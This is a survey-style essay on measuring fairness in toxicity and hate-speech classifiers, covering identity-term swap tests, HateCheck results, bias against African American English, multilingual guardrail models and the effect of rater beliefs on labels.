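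Swapping identity words from a list produces pairs such as "white house" and "black house", which have nothing to do with fairness. It also can't turn "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to temple", which requires changing two words. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues use large language models to write the swapped versions, because word lists don't account for grammar, context or subtle references to a group.

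### Passing one test and failing the other

Even with perfect swaps, the test does not measure equality of opportunity. Here are 200 invented harmless comments, with the score that each would get from its wording apart from the identity term:

| Harmless comments | Score from wording | About gay people | About straight people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday remarks | 0.4 | 80 | 98 |
| Reports of abuse | 0.6 | 18 | 2 |
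| Reports that repeat violent threats | 0.9 | 2 | 0 |

The first classifier ignores identity terms, so swapping them doesn't change its output and it passes the swap test perfectly. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags 20% of the harmless comments about gay people and 2% of those about straight people, so it fails equality of opportunity as the author interprets it. The rates differ because people who write about gay people more often have abuse to report.

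The second classifier subtracts 0.3 from the score of any comment that mentions gay people. Of the comments about gay people, it flags only the two that repeat threats, and of those about straight people, it still flags the two reports of abuse. The FPR is 2% for both groups, so the author's reading holds. But swapping the identity word now always changes the score by 0.3. "A stranger told me he hates gay people" scores 0.3 and stays up, while the same sentence about straight people scores 0.6 and gets flagged. Separate thresholds for each group, which Hardt and colleagues use to meet their criterion, create the same conflict.

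Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, found the first pattern in a real model that predicted people's occupations from online biographies. They set the weight of every gendered word to zero, so swapping those words made no difference to the predictions. For most of the 28 occupations, the TPR still differed between women and men because other words in the biographies correlate with gender. In two ordinary models, the swap test and the group comparison sometimes disagreed about which gender the model favoured, for example among pastors.

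### Whether one kind of fairness brings the other

Training a classifier to reduce swap differences may also reduce differences in error rates between identity terms. Garg and colleagues trained classifiers with a penalty on swap differences and then compared error rates between pairs of identity terms. A strong penalty cut the swap gap on harmless comments from 0.14 to 0.007. The average difference in false positive rate fell from 8.4 percentage points to 3.9, but the average difference in true positive rate rose from 8.2 to 10.4. A much weaker penalty only halved the swap gap, but it reduced both differences, to 5.8 points for false positives and 7.8 for true positives.

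Asymmetric pairs explain some of the toxic comments that the penalized classifier missed. With the strongest penalty the researchers tried, it missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier had caught, and caught only 20 that the ordinary one had missed. One of the researchers judged 27 of the 83 to have an asymmetric counterfactual. In Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' experiments, restricting the swaps did not clearly solve the problem. FPRs on harmless news sentences became much more even across groups, but the spread of TPRs hardly changed on Gab and grew slightly on Stormfront.

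Pruksachatkun and colleagues tested a more general kind of training, which teaches a classifier to keep its decision when near-synonyms replace any of the words. Its synonym lists put "women" next to "girl", but not "boy". They tried it on a small neural network and on BERT, a larger pretrained language model, and then added pairs such as "he" and "she" to the lists. The differences below are sums over gender and sexual orientation groups, like those Dixon and colleagues computed:

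| Classifier | FPR difference | TPR difference | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 0.197 | 0.311 | 0.957 |
| Small network, synonyms | 0.005 | 0.179 | 0.913 |
| Small network, synonyms and gender pairs | 0.062 | 0.175 | 0.947 |
| BERT, ordinary | 0.290 | 0.263 | 0.914 |
| BERT, synonyms | 0.144 | 0.142 | 0.918 |
| BERT, synonyms and gender pairs | 0.176 | 0.171 | 0.968 |

Synonym training brought both classifiers closer to equalized odds, though it was not designed to equalize group error rates. Adding the gender pairs undid some of the gain. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suspect this is because the pairs covered only men and women, while the test also covered sexual orientation and non-binary people. A classifier that never flags anything would score a perfect zero on this measure. The small network's score of 0.005 came with a clear loss of AUC, so it may have scored well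 partly because it flags very little text about any group.

FPR gaps narrowed in all these experiments, but TPR gaps did not. Swap training therefore seems reasonable for protecting people who write harmless comments but unreliable for protecting the targets of abuse.

### What practitioners choose

People who build classifiers have to decide which test to trust. Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, asked 24 machine learning practitioners to choose one of three toxicity classifiers for an imaginary social media platform. All three were versions of BERT:

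| Model | Balanced accuracy | Comments whose decision survives every swap | Average gap in balanced accuracy for minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 89.6% | 49.7% | 6.0 points |
| B, trained to treat similar sentences alike | 88.3% | 73.6% | 4.5 points |
| C, trained for accuracy in each group | 88.3% | 72.3% | 4.6 points |

In this table, training for either kind of fairness also achieved almost all of the other kind, at least as measured by balanced accuracy. Participants chose a model three times, first after seeing overall accuracy, then after seeing accuracy on comments about particular groups, and finally after seeing four sentences with different identity words filled in. They did not see the table.

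After the first view, 88% of participants chose A. After the group view, half chose C and 42% still chose A. After the swapped sentences, 67% chose B. In a final round, participants could run their own tests, and 46% chose B, 38% A and 17% C. Their choices tended to follow the measure on screen. But everyone saw the views in the same order, so some people may have changed their minds because they had learned more.

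The reasons they gave after seeing the group view match the two readings of equality of opportunity. All ten who chose A wanted to catch as much abuse of minorities as possible. Most of those who chose C were worried about harmless comments being flagged. Their worry was justified, because A wrongly flagged about 40% of the harmless comments containing words such as "black" or "African American".

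The swapped sentences had a different weakness. Most participants who chose B thought all four sentences were harmless, so a classifier that flags nothing would have looked perfect on them. Participants also found it hard to invent sentences of their own. In 54 of the 97 tests of this kind, they reused a ready-made sentence with new identity words, and nobody tried a sentence where the swap would change the right answer.

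### HateCheck

*HateCheck*, by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), is a ready-made checklist that can help with this. They asked 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate what moderation systems get wrong, then turned the answers and earlier research into 29 tests, each for one kind of sentence, such as threats, misspelt hate or reclaimed slurs. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain harmless ones that resemble them. Most sentences come from templates filled in for seven groups, so some comparisons change only the identity word. Others keep the identity word and change the rest of the sentence, as in "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants". At least four of five annotators agreed with the label of each of the 3,728 sentences.

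Röttger and colleagues tested two versions of BERT trained on different collections of tweets, Perspective's score for identity attacks, and a commercial service called SiftNinja. These are the shares of harmless sentences that each wrongly flagged, with the share of hateful sentences missed in the last row:

| Sentences | BERT 1 | BERT 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention ("I live with two [identity]") | 79% | 41% | 16% | 0% |
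| Positive mention ("I love [identity]") | 78% | 47% | 46% | 0% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 73% | 67% | 84% | 20% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 71% | 70% | 82% | 21% |
| All hateful sentences (missed) | 24% | 34% | 10% | 91% |

SiftNinja did well on harmless sentences only because it flagged almost nothing. Perspective was about equally accurate for all seven groups (79.6% to 80.8% on the shared templates), but it flagged more than four fifths of counter-speech. On a real site, it would probably have unequal FPRs, like the first classifier in the invented example, because heavily attacked groups have more abuse to answer and so more counter-speech would be about them. The first BERT model classified 35% of the sentences about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups, even though the templates were identical.

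Prompted language models improved on plain identity mentions before they improved on counter-speech. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama-3 wrongly flagged 8% of neutral mentions and 15% of positive ones, but 94% of sentences that quote hate to condemn it. Mistral and Flan-T5 wrongly flagged 77% and 85% of these quotations.

Results were much better by September 2026. Wang and Song tested four models, all of which had a balanced accuracy above 95% on the whole checklist. MiniMax M3.1 Flash still wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 quotations (16%), with the errors spread evenly across groups. It also came closest to passing the swap test on abuse, since changing the group changed its decision for 0.9% of hateful templates, compared with 10.5% for Hy4 Preview.

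All four models got the same 26 sentences wrong, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of groups that HateCheck's definition doesn't cover, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels them non-hateful, but a site that moderates toxicity would want them flagged.

High scores on HateCheck call for some caution because its sentences have been public for years, and newer models may have been trained on them. Röttger and colleagues also say that a good result only rules out a particular weakness. Coverage is narrower outside English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

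### Praise that raises the score

Perspective flagged positive statements about groups almost three times as often as neutral ones, although praise should normally suggest that a comment is harmless. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) looked inside a classifier to see how it combines positive words with identity terms. They used a version of Detoxify already trained to reduce bias across identity groups.

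The researchers took 100 adjectives at each of five levels, from very negative to very positive, and put them into the sentence "They are [adjective]". The classifier represents each sentence internally as a list of numbers, and averaging these lists for one level gives a direction that represents that sentiment, such as very negative. The researchers then calculated the share of 1,000 random tweets whose toxicity score would rise with a tiny step in each direction. The share was 87% for very negative adjectives, 47% for negative ones and zero for the rest, as one would hope.

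When a group's name replaced "they", though, neutral adjectives raised the toxicity score for every group tested except women and disabled people. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, even very positive adjectives raised it, so adding "Black people are wonderful" to a conversation could raise its toxicity score. Nejadgholi and colleagues call this a failure of procedural fairness, meaning that the classifier uses the same information differently for different groups. Their measure counts the tweets whose scores would rise but doesn't measure by how much, so it can't be converted into an FPR.

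The classifier made the opposite mistake with sentences about disabled people. Even very negative adjectives did not raise the toxicity score, which suggests that the classifier would miss insults against disabled people. This fits the later audit of commercial services, most of which missed much of the abuse aimed at them.

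## Error rates on African American English and other dialects

Tests built on identity terms show how a classifier treats comments about a group, but people can also have harmless comments removed because of how they write, even if they mention no group. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English (AAE), a score of 95%.

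African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. For example, "be" in "I be tripping" marks a habitual action. Many, but not all, African Americans use AAE, and some of its speakers are not African American. Even so, researchers often use dialect as a stand-in for an author's race.

### Estimating dialect from location and wording

Most of these studies rely on a statistical model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built from tweets with a recorded location in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). For each tweet, they looked up the shares of white, black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the census block group it came from, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 people. They averaged these shares over all of a user's tweets to get four numbers per user. After filtering out retweets, promotional messages and accounts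 with 1,000 or more followers, they had 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users.

The model assumes that each word in a tweet comes from one of four vocabularies, one for each census category. It also assumes that an author's mix of vocabularies resembles the mix of people where they live. The chance that a word w comes from vocabulary k is roughly proportional to

(frequency of w in vocabulary k) × (nₖ + 10πₖ)

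Here nₖ is the number of other words in the tweet that the model currently assigns to vocabulary k, and πₖ is that category's share of the author's neighbourhood. A tweet's AAE score is the share of its words that the model ultimately assigns to the African American vocabulary.

If we ignore the rest of the tweet, the odds that a word comes from the African American vocabulary start at 1 to 4 for a user who tweets from areas that are 20% black and 80% white. "Iont", a spelling of "I don't", is about 930 times as common in that vocabulary as in the others, which raises the odds to more than 230 to 1. A word that is equally common in every vocabulary leaves the odds at 1 to 4.

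The 10 in the formula gives the neighbourhood as much weight as ten words, and the average tweet has only 9.4 words. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) points out that a tweet in standard English can therefore get a high AAE score just because of where its author lives. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) lists a tweet consisting only of "Smh", a common abbreviation of "shaking my head", with an AAE score of 90%.

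The model captures real features of the dialect. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as common in the African American vocabulary as elsewhere. Three grammatical constructions, including the habitual "be", were 9 to 14 times as frequent in tweets by users with high AAE scores as in tweets by users with high white scores. However, these constructions are most frequent in tweets that score between 70% and 80% and become rarer above that, so studies that keep only tweets scoring above 80% exclude that range.

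The AAE score is a weak guide to an author's race. Sap and colleagues compared it with the race that 4,132 Twitter users had given in a survey and found a correlation of 0.21 between the score and being African American.

Blodgett and colleagues also found that a popular language-identification program classified 13.2% of tweets by high-AAE users as not English, compared with 7.6% of tweets by users with high white scores. Nearly all of these were mistakes. Of the 300 tweets the team checked that this program or Twitter's own had classified as non-English, only three were clearly in another language. A site that uses such a program to send only English comments to its toxicity classifier would wrongly exclude a larger share of AAE comments than of others.

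### Flagging rates in five Twitter datasets

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, used the dialect model to compare five collections of labelled tweets. They trained a simple classifier on each one, using the frequencies of words and short phrases. They then ran all five classifiers on 1.1 million "black-aligned" tweets, by users whose average AAE score was at least 80%, and 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets chosen in the same way. From each set they drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets and averaged the share that received each label. These are the main results:

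| Training data | Predicted label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem, 2016 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson and others, 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson and others, 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and others, 2017 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
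| Founta and others, 2018 | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta and others, 2018 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

With a million draws from each set, even tiny differences are statistically significant, so their size matters more. The one reversal, in the first row, probably means little because a single user wrote 99% of the racist tweets in that dataset. Most of those tweets were about Muslims, so the classifier had few examples of other kinds of racism to learn from.

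The black-aligned and white-aligned tweets had no toxicity labels, so the study tests demographic parity and not equality of opportunity. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets may contain different amounts of abuse and that their data can't rule this out as the explanation for their results.

Treating the gap as evidence of unequal errors therefore requires an assumption about base rates. If both sets had the same TPR and FPR, the gap in flagging would equal the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). The flagging gap in the last row of the table is 9.8 percentage points, and TPR − FPR can't exceed 1, so equal error rates would require abuse to be at least 9.8 points more common in black-aligned tweets. The dataset's creators estimate that only 0.1% to 3% of all tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. If the base rate were 3% in both sets, the FPR would be at least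 15% for black-aligned tweets and at most about 8% for white-aligned ones.

Unequal errors are therefore the more likely explanation, as long as casual swearing does not count as abuse. If every friendly use of "bitch" counted, the base rates of abuse could be much higher and further apart.

### Error rates on labelled tweets

Sap and colleagues measured errors directly, on labelled tweets. They used two of the same collections, one published by Davidson and others in 2017 (the Davidson dataset) and one by Founta and others (the Founta dataset). In both, the labels themselves correlate with dialect. A tweet's AAE score had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and 0.36 with "abusive" in the Founta dataset. The correlation with the hate speech label was much weaker, at −0.06 in the Davidson dataset and 0.14 in the Founta dataset.

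Part of the reason may be how researchers collected the tweets. The Davidson dataset started from a list of terms associated with hate speech, and some terms on such lists are common in AAE. The dataset therefore contains many AAE tweets with those terms and few without them, much as the Wikipedia comments contained too few harmless uses of "gay".

The team trained a small neural network on most of each dataset and tested it on the rest. The figures below are the shares of tweets that got a label from the classifier although raters had given them a different one:

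| Training data | Wrongly predicted label | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson dataset | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson dataset | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Davidson dataset | None | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta dataset | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta dataset | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Founta dataset | None | 4.2% | 30.5% |

In this table, among tweets that raters had not labeled offensive, the classifier was about five times as likely to label an AAE tweet offensive as a white-aligned one. Sap and colleagues conclude that the differences in false positive rate violate equality of opportunity.

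The 46.3% only approximates the FPR for harmless tweets, because tweets "not labelled offensive" include those labelled hate speech, which make up 26% of them in the Davidson dataset. Any hate speech that the classifier called merely offensive is therefore counted in the figure. The figure is also imprecise because the test set had only about 840 tweets without the "offensive" label, and AAE tweets were probably a minority of these. Both problems are smaller in the Founta dataset, which is four times as large and in which hateful tweets are only 7% of those not labelled abusive. The gap there is still 26.0% against 4.5%.

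The "none" rows show the opposite kind of error. In the Davidson dataset, every tweet not labelled "none" is offensive or hateful, so the share of these tweets wrongly called "none" is the FNR. The classifier missed 7.9% of the toxic white-aligned tweets and 1.1% of the toxic AAE tweets. It therefore flagged AAE tweets at a higher rate among both toxic and non-toxic tweets, which violates both halves of equalized odds. In the Founta dataset, the share wrongly called "none" also includes spam that the classifier called normal. These FNRs don't test the target's reading, because they group tweets by how the author writes and not by whom the tweet attacks.

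Accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because on the Davidson dataset the classifier labelled 94.3% of AAE tweets correctly, compared with 87.5% of white-aligned ones. This is presumably because raters had labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive and the classifier nearly always gave those tweets the same label.

Sap and colleagues also ran both classifiers on two large collections of tweets without toxicity labels. In Blodgett and colleagues' collection, the average predicted probability of "offensive" was 38.7% for AAE tweets and 18.5% for tweets in white-aligned English, and for "abusive" it was 24.6% and 11.4%. The other collection has 5.4 million tweets by the survey participants who had reported their race, 374 of them African American and 3,184 white. The average for "offensive" was 20.0% for African American participants' tweets and 13.5% for white participants' tweets, and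 for "abusive" it was 10.8% and 7.4%.

The ratio fell from about 2.1 between dialects to about 1.5 between races, as expected if many African Americans often tweet in other varieties of English. The second comparison has the advantage of not depending on the dialect model. But both comparisons again concern demographic parity, and Sap and colleagues say in a footnote that they need to assume the average tweet is not inherently more toxic in one dialect than in another.

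### Whether offensive words explain the gap

Part of the disparity may arise because the groups differ somewhat in how often they use offensive words. The N-word spelled with a final "-a" appears in about 2.25% of Davidson and colleagues' black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, and "bitch" appears in 1.7% and 0.5%. The dialect model could exaggerate such differences because it learns from word frequencies, so a swear word that is common in black neighbourhoods raises a tweet's AAE score.

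Davidson and colleagues addressed the objection by repeating their comparison on tweets that all contain the same word. These are the results for the classifiers trained on the Davidson and Founta datasets:

| Training data | Predicted label | N-word with "-a": black-aligned | N-word with "-a": white-aligned | "Bitch": black-aligned | "Bitch": white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson dataset | Hate speech | 57.8% | 64.5% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
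| Davidson dataset | Offensive | 41.8% | 34.7% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| Founta dataset | Hate speech | 91.2% | 93.0% | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| Founta dataset | Abusive | 8.6% | 6.7% | 92.5% | 96.8% |

They conclude that the bias mostly persists, though it is usually smaller, and this is true of some individual labels. With the Founta dataset, for example, black-aligned tweets containing "bitch" were 2.7 times as likely as white-aligned ones to be classified as hate speech. But a site that flags both kinds of label would see no gap here, because the classifiers give one label or the other to about 99% or 100% of tweets containing either word, whoever wrote them.

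The two words account for only a small part of the gap in flagging rates. The Founta classifier flagged 28.9% of black-aligned tweets and 14.1% of white-aligned ones as hateful or abusive, but at most 3.95% of the black-aligned tweets and 0.65% of the white-aligned ones contain either word. Even if the classifier flagged every tweet with one of the words, it must still have flagged about 26% of the remaining black-aligned tweets and 14% of the remaining white-aligned ones.

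Other words could account for the rest. Sap and colleagues checked this by removing all tweets containing a given word, one word at a time, and recalculating the correlations between labels and dialect. Almost all the correlations remained. The exception was the label "hateful" in the Founta dataset, whose correlation with AAE fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they removed tweets containing the N-word ending in "-a" or "-as". This shows that no single word produces the general pattern, although several words together still could.

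If harmless AAE tweets contain more words that a classifier has learned to treat as toxic, more of them will be removed. That would explain the unequal false positive rates, but it would not excuse them when equality of opportunity is defined for tweet authors, by comparing only harmless tweets. The objection that the tweets themselves differ succeeds against comparisons of flagging rates, because a difference in real abuse could produce the whole gap. It succeeds against comparisons of error rates on labelled tweets only if raters applied the same standard to both dialects.

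### Telling raters which dialect they are reading

Sap and colleagues tested that standard with an experiment on 1,351 tweets from both datasets. Crowd workers, about three quarters of them white, judged whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. One set of workers saw only the tweet. Another set also saw which dialect the model had assigned to it, and a third was told the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. For AAE tweets, the answers were:

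| What workers saw | "Yes", offensive to anyone | "Yes", offensive to me |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

On the question about anyone, both kinds of information made a statistically significant difference. On the question about the workers themselves, only race did.

The result doesn't come purely from knowing the dialect, because the instructions also told these two sets of workers that certain words, such as the N-word with "-a", are harmless in AAE. Some workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment therefore shows that labels for AAE tweets depend heavily on what raters know, but it can't show that the lower figures are correct. (Raters' own beliefs matter too.)

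If the lower figures are closer to the truth, the earlier table understates the problem for AAE authors. In the Davidson dataset, the classifier flagged 98.9% of the AAE tweets that raters had labelled offensive or hateful. If any of these tweets were harmless, nearly all of the harmless ones were false positives, but the test counted them as correct.

### Newer classifiers and language models

Later audits mostly confirm that AAE gets higher scores, but they provide less evidence about errors. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested Perspective and two versions of Detoxify, one trained to reduce bias. They counted how many expressions from an AAE dictionary appeared in tweets, YouTube film reviews and transcribed interviews. A fifth of the tweets without any of these expressions got Perspective scores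 of at least 0.25, while a fifth of those with one or more scored about 0.55 or higher.

Their study also provides further evidence against the objection about offensive words, because it controls for swearing, sexual words and grammar. With these controls, AAE expressions still raised Perspective's scores for all three kinds of text. On tweets, the effect was about a quarter as large as that of swear words. For the less biased version of Detoxify, the effect was not significant on tweets but was significant on film reviews and interviews.

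However, the dictionary may not be a good measure of dialect. The interviews came from two collections, one with African American speakers and one with white speakers from Ohio. Based on counts from Resende and colleagues, both groups used the listed expressions at almost the same rate, 0.96 and 0.97 per sentence. Many entries must therefore also be common outside AAE, so the effect may partly reflect informal English in general.

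Ghimire ran an older toxicity model by the makers of Detoxify on 10,000 tweets with AAE scores above 80% and 10,000 with white scores above 80%. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the AAE tweets and 0.15 for the white ones. The median for the AAE tweets was only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets produced much of the difference. Ghimire also reports a higher "false positive rate" for AAE at every threshold between the extremes, but calculates it by assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. Without that assumption, the rate is just the share of tweets flagged, as are Davidson and colleagues' figures.

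Large language models seem to show the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models from the United States, Europe and China rated AAE texts as more toxic than texts in standard American English. All 19 rated AAE texts as less professional, with an average difference of 0.77, compared with 0.09 for toxicity. A small average difference can still matter for moderation if it is concentrated in texts near a site's threshold, but averages don't show whether it is.

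Reclaimed slurs are a harder test. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language and guardrail models, along with Perspective, on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the community targeted by the slur had judged each post, assuming that its author was also a member. By majority vote, about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense.

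The guardrail model WildGuard flagged all the reclaimed posts. Every system did worst on the N-word, where nearly all of them agreed with the community's judgement less often than expected by chance. Labelling every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt.

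Definitions did not help every system, and they could lower scores for harmless posts without helping a system distinguish those posts from abuse. When Chance and Chang instructed ShieldGemma that reclaimed language is allowed, its scores fell for derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones. On a real site, this would spare some harmless posts but let more abuse through.

Several of these models date from 2024, and WildGuard was built to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The models that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 were much more accurate on HateCheck, although one still wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs. Current models therefore probably still treat AAE more harshly, but how much more is uncertain. Finding out would require a test like the one on the Davidson and Founta datasets, using current models and labels from people who know the dialect.

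### Other varieties and languages

Similar problems affect other communities whose friendly language can look hostile. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes of tweets by well-known American drag queens. A toxicity classifier rated many of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults, which the 2021 study describes as a way of coping with hostility from outsiders, and the classifier scored these insults as if they were sincere.

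The comparison with white nationalists mixes two problems. Friendly insults scored as toxic are false positives, while the low scores of white nationalists may reflect politely worded racism, which a toxicity score can miss. In Chance and Chang's test, the systems' agreement with community members was generally low on a slur against gay men, though higher than on the N-word.

Sabadin and colleagues, who all have ties to a company that develops moderation software, also ran their own test of five openly available systems in eleven languages. They used sentences from HateCheck and its multilingual version. The harmless ones resemble hate speech, for example because they quote it or negate it, while the hateful ones express contempt without slurs or swearing. These are the results for two guardrail models in four of the languages:

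| Language | Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard 8B | Hateful missed, Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless flagged, PolyGuard | Hateful missed, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models performed poorly on Hindi written in Latin letters, as people often write it online. Their AUC for separating hateful sentences from harmless ones was 0.54, close to guessing. They also flagged fewer sentences of either kind, which gave Hindi speakers the lowest FPR from both models. A fairness test that uses only FPR would therefore favor a model that fails to process a language.

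Larger guardrail models widened the gap between Arabic and Hindi and the other nine languages. The average AUC across those nine was 0.65 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the two larger ones. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54.

Sabadin and colleagues also conclude that PolyGuard fails Arabic speakers in both directions, since it flags harmless sentences more often in Arabic than in any other language and misses more hate than in any other language except Hindi. The evidence that it flags more harmless sentences in Arabic is weak, because when many languages are compared, some will come last by chance. If ten languages all had a true error rate of 10% and the test had 100 sentences in each, the best and worst would still differ by about nine points on average. PolyGuard's false positive rates range over 12.3 points, and the researchers calculate that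 chance alone would produce a range of 12.6. The differences in missed hate are much larger than chance would produce, so the evidence is stronger that these models protect Arabic and Hindi speakers less.

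## Whether the labels can serve as ground truth

These tests calculate every error rate by comparing a classifier's decisions with labels that human raters chose. One objection to using equality of opportunity for moderation at all is that the criterion needs correct labels, and toxicity labels are only raters' judgements, which vary with the raters' identities and beliefs. If raters misjudge one group's comments more often than another's, a classifier's measured error rates can be equal across the groups even though its real error rates differ.

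### How wrong labels hide wrongful removals

Suppose the members of a group post 1,000 comments, of which 900 are harmless, and raters wrongly label 100 of the harmless ones as toxic. Suppose also that a classifier trained on these labels reproduces them exactly. A tester looking for false positives checks the 800 comments labelled harmless, finds that none were flagged, and reports an FPR of zero, but the classifier actually flagged 100 of the 900 harmless comments, or 11%. If raters labelled another group's comments correctly, the measured FPR would be zero for both groups, and the classifier would appear to satisfy equality of opportunity, read as equal FPRs.

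Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give a general formula. Write e for the share of a group's harmless comments that raters wrongly label toxic. Then

real FPR = e × measured TPR + (1 − e) × measured FPR

In the example, e is 1/9, the measured TPR is 100% and the measured FPR is zero, so the real FPR is again 11%. In a less extreme case, a classifier has a measured TPR of 80% and a measured FPR of 5% in each of two groups. If raters mislabel 11% of one group's harmless comments and 2% of the other's, the real FPRs are about 13% and 6.5%.

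The formula rests on an assumption that is easy to miss. The classifier must treat a mislabelled comment like any other comment with the same label. It will tend to do so if the raters' mistakes follow a pattern it can learn, such as a dislike of certain dialect words. Wang and colleagues describe the mistakes as random within each group, but a classifier can't learn random mistakes. If raters had simply clicked the wrong button 100 times, a good classifier would leave those comments up. The two cases look like this:

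| | Mistakes follow a pattern, classifier copies them | Mistakes are random, classifier ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Measured FPR | 0 of 800 (0%) | 0 of 800 (0%) |
| Real FPR | 100 of 900 (11%) | 0 of 900 (0%) |
| Measured TPR | 200 of 200 (100%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Real TPR | 100 of 100 (100%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |

If the mistakes are harmless comments labelled toxic at random, the measured FPR is still correct, because the comments labelled harmless are a random sample of all harmless comments, and only the measured TPR is wrong. This helps to explain a theorem in *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) about labels that randomly deny the good outcome to some deserving members of one group. Under certain conditions, training for equality of opportunity on these labels still finds the best classifier, whereas training for equalized odds rules it out.

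So the objection holds only if raters make mistakes that a classifier can learn. This seems likely for African American English (AAE), because the classifier trained on the Davidson dataset closely followed its raters.

Even random labeling errors can raise false positive rates if developers try to equalize true positive rates. Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of the women's labels in an income dataset at random and trained a classifier to have equal true positive rates for women and men. It did this largely by predicting the same outcome for most people. Its false positive rate rose from 53% to 78% for women and from 47% to 84% for men, even though none of the men's labels had changed.

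### How much raters' beliefs matter

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts. Five were racist towards Black people, five were in AAE and five contained swearing, with no overlap between the sets. Participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs. These are the correlations between their answers and how offensive they found the posts, with a dash where the study found nothing significant:

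| Rater's belief | Anti-Black posts | AAE posts | Swearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | – | – |
| Hate speech is harmful | 0.45 | – | – |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | – | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | – | 0.25 |

The correlation of −0.51 is large for a study of this kind. It means scores on the scale of racist beliefs account for about a quarter of the variation in how offensive people found the anti-Black posts. The rater's race mattered less, with Black participants rating these posts 3.85 out of 5 on average and white participants 3.59.

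Participants' beliefs had little bearing on how they rated the AAE posts. Those with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call the posts racist (a correlation of 0.09), and Black and white participants did not differ detectably in how offensive they found the posts. However, the five AAE posts contained no swearing or slurs, which are the words most likely to divide raters.

A second study included such words and more closely resembled ordinary data collection. Its 173 raters judged 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters assigned to each post. This time conservatives rated AAE posts as both more offensive and more racist. The effect on racism ratings was more than twice as large for posts containing the N-word with "-a" (a coefficient of 0.47, versus 0.21 for AAE posts overall). The rater's race again made no detectable difference for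 AAE.

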